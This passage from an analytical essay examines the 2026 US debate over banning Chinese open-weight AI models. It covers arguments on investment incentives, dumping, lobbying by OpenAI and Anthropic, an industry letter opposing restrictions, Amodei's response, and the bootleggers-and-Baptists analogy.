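Ball's mechanism is therefore sound, and it could matter at today's lags. But another closed lab can do the same damage. If a closed rival caught up after two months and competition cut the first lab's income to $350 million a month, the first lab would take in $5.5 billion and lose money, even if open-weight models did not exist.

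The argument also justifies only a delay for open models, not a ban. In the example, a rule that kept open models six months behind would be enough to make the investment profitable, and a permanent ban would protect the lab long after it had earned its money back. Patents similarly protect an inventor for a limited time, and they require the inventor to publish how the invention works.

Not everyone wants faster progress. Lambert accepts that open models may slow the frontier, but he calls this good for society because it leaves more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring. Wanting faster progress is also in some tension with the misuse argument, on which more capable models are more dangerous. Someone could consistently want the strongest models to arrive soon and stay closed, perhaps to keep America ahead of China's army. But that person is relying on a security argument,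 and would have to show that OpenAI's extra revenue would widen the lead more efficiently than, say, stricter chip controls.

### The replies to Ball

Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, replied that Ball's argument was hidden protectionism. The description fits a policy that shields American companies from Chinese competition so they can charge more. But governments sometimes have good reasons to protect an industry, so the label alone doesn't refute Ball.

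Stout argues in more detail on the blog Truth on the Market that when open models nearly match closed ones, parts of the market are becoming a commodity business, and that this need not stop investment. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, and it became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud industry. Companies made money from products they built around it. Stout also thinks that Ball contradicts himself. If frontier models are valuable, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch to open models, the frontier models were not worth the premium.

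That last step doesn't follow, because a customer who waits four months for a cheaper equivalent may value the original highly but prefer not to pay for it. If enough customers wait, nobody pays for the original, and patents are usually justified as a way to prevent this.

The comparison with Linux also has a weakness, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Open-source software depends mostly on programmers who contribute their time, while training a model takes a lot of hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for. Companies that sell something else might pay, such as Amazon, which published Ergo and rents out servers, or Nvidia, which sells chips. So open weights could dominate without the state paying for everything, but these companies would probably spend only as much as helped their main business.

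Stout finds a trade complaint more plausible. When a state-backed company sells a product below cost to damage a foreign industry, trade lawyers call it dumping, and there are established remedies for it. He wants anyone making this complaint to prove that the prices are too low and have caused injury. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China offers some evidence. It says that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and sell at prices that American developers struggle to match.

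Heavy losses alone prove little, since OpenAI also spends more than twice what it earns, with investors covering the difference. Stout adds that dumping usually pays only if the company can raise its prices later, which is hard to do with something it has given away. The committees reply, in effect, that the price rises have begun, because new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. Such licences could let companies charge more for future models, but a customer who disliked Moonshot's new terms could keep using an older Kimi model or switch to Amazon Ergo, so Moonshot could not raise its prices very far.

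### Investment in 2026

If open-weight models strongly discouraged investment, there should have been signs of it after Kimi K3's launch, but there are few. Forlini reports that within two weeks of the launch, Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist. The deal gave the start-up access to ten times more computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic each increased revenue by almost half in the third quarter, and both have since released stronger models.

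This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia had its own reason to invest, because Safe Superintelligence will buy its chips. Spending might also have grown faster without Kimi K3. Forlini's newsletter links to a Fortune article about the $400 billion that Amazon and Microsoft are spending on AI. The article's headline describes investors as "low on patience", and cheap open models are unlikely to make them more patient.

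Expectations of future profit appear to matter more than current sales. The rough estimate of the sales OpenAI and Anthropic together lose to open models leaves out any effect on prices, but even its high end is less than a tenth of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter. Investors cover that loss because they expect large profits later. Open models could therefore do real damage by lowering those expectations, but nobody has shown that they have.

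The investor Tunguz argues that competition usually speeds up innovation, and points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models and that Moonshot built a new design for Kimi. These examples are good evidence that competition makes models cheaper, but they don't show that companies facing it can pay for the largest training runs.

The effect Ball describes is real, but nobody knows how large it is. It would reasonably support a short delay that a government already wanted for security reasons, but by itself it is a poor reason to ban a product that thousands of companies use.

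### The lobbying record

The accusation that the incumbents sought a restriction for their own benefit became prominent that same week. On July 20, Axios quoted a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI labs "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. The claim would matter if true, but it comes from one anonymous person who did not name a lab. An ally could also be a think tank acting on its own beliefs.

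The New York Times had more sources. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. It spoke to more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies, which were both planning to sell shares to the public, would persuade the White House and lock in their position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that China's progress is a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI and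 Microsoft over copyright.)

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a proposal that called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that countries wanting the best access to American AI technology should ban Chinese models that create security risks. A spokesperson then said the company did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek and was only proposing conditions for countries that wanted American computing power. Even under that interpretation, OpenAI was asking the US government to make other countries exclude a competitor.

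David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, was the most outspoken accuser. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned of controls driven by "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules bent to suit them when the rules are supposed to restrain them. Two days later he wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition."

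Sacks then singled out Anthropic on a podcast, saying it "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He argued that calling Chinese models stolen would also hurt the American companies that build on them, such as Cursor and Thinking Machines, which both started from Kimi K2.5. That is a good point about the effects of a restriction, but it doesn't show what Anthropic wanted, and Sacks offered little evidence that does. He is also a venture capitalist, and start-ups generally benefit from cheap models.

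### The industry letter

Opponents of a ban organised quickly. On July 24, nearly 200 start-ups warned President Trump that banning Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, in his first post on X. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed it at first. The copy on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) now lists about 270, including Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

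The letter argues that open weights let companies avoid paying frontier-model prices for easy tasks, create competition among cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. It admits that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. To address these risks, it proposes giving defenders equally capable models and supporting open development with more computing power and shared data. It also asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas."

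OpenAI's signature is weaker evidence against the charge that it wanted a ban than it seems, because the letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still ask officials to restrict Moonshot. The day before the letter appeared, journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban on Chinese models. According to Forlini, he said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. She suggests that OpenAI may mainly fear a government that decides which models companies can offer, which is plausible after what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

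Many signatories, including Nvidia, Together AI, Fireworks and Replit, also had a financial interest. Lambert's Interconnects signed too, as did DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees were investigating over Chinese models. Google's position is harder to explain by revenue alone, because its cheap closed models might gain more from a ban than anyone else's. But Google also rents out servers and publishes open-weight models, so it may have judged that it had more to lose than to gain from a ban.

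### Anthropic's reply

Three days after the letter, Dario Amodei answered the accusation in a statement for Anthropic. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Instead of a ban, he proposed chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and mandatory safety tests.

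Amodei's denial and the New York Times report can both be true. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, while the newspaper described a push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Anthropic has openly supported such restrictions for years, in the form of limits on chips and distillation. What it told officials in private may have been much the same or may have gone further, and no published document settles which.

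Amodei's proposals would also affect Anthropic's income. Chip controls slow down Moonshot, and a crackdown on distillation makes Claude harder to copy, so both serve Anthropic's interests whatever his reasons for wanting them. His support for mandatory testing is better evidence of his motives, because testing could delay Anthropic's own models and cost it perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a month. That support suggests he is sincere, though less strongly than it would if open-weight developers could pass the same tests as easily as Anthropic. The weak bill that Anthropic circulated in October is evidence against his sincerity.

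The company has sometimes accepted serious consequences for its principles. PPC Land notes that in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued to block the blacklisting. The refusal makes it harder to believe that Anthropic cares only about revenue, but it is weak evidence on whether revenue influenced its views on Chinese competitors. Amodei himself may not know whether it did, because people who sincerely fear a technology can easily come to believe that their competitors' version is the dangerous one.

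### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in 1983. Laws in parts of the American South banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or approve of each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

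In the dispute over open weights, the Baptists are people who fear pandemics or cyberattacks and the bootleggers are companies that would sell more hosted access, and Anthropic could be both. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a security case for testing every model, Chinese or American, as a condition of selling it, which is close to what Amodei wants. The opponents of restriction are also a mixed group, since both Nvidia and the non-profit research group EleutherAI signed the industry letter.

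Yandle's story also shows why a motive does not settle whether a rule is justified. Whether closing the shops on Sundays prevented fatal accidents did not depend on how much the bootleggers earned or how sincere the Baptists were. Similarly, whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a network depends on the model, and the British government's testers could measure this without asking what Anthropic hoped to gain.

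Motive matters when outsiders have to take a company's word for something. In their warning about the exploits that Z.ai's newest model can build, for example, the House committees rely on a report by an unnamed American frontier developer, and any such developer competes with Z.ai. The committees also cite NIST, the government standards agency, which called the model the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks released so far. The developer's claim warrants caution until someone independent repeats the test, which is possible because the weights are public. Anthropic's claims about distillation are harder to check.

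Motive is also a reason to read a rule's details closely. The bootleggers wanted the shops closed, but they would have opposed a law that stopped people from drinking. A rule that forbids American companies to use Kimi, but leaves criminals with their copies and closed models untested, would suit the incumbents and do little about misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit less from a rule that made them wait for the same test as Amazon, and any attempt by their lobbyists to weaken it would be better evidence about their motives than anything they said in July.
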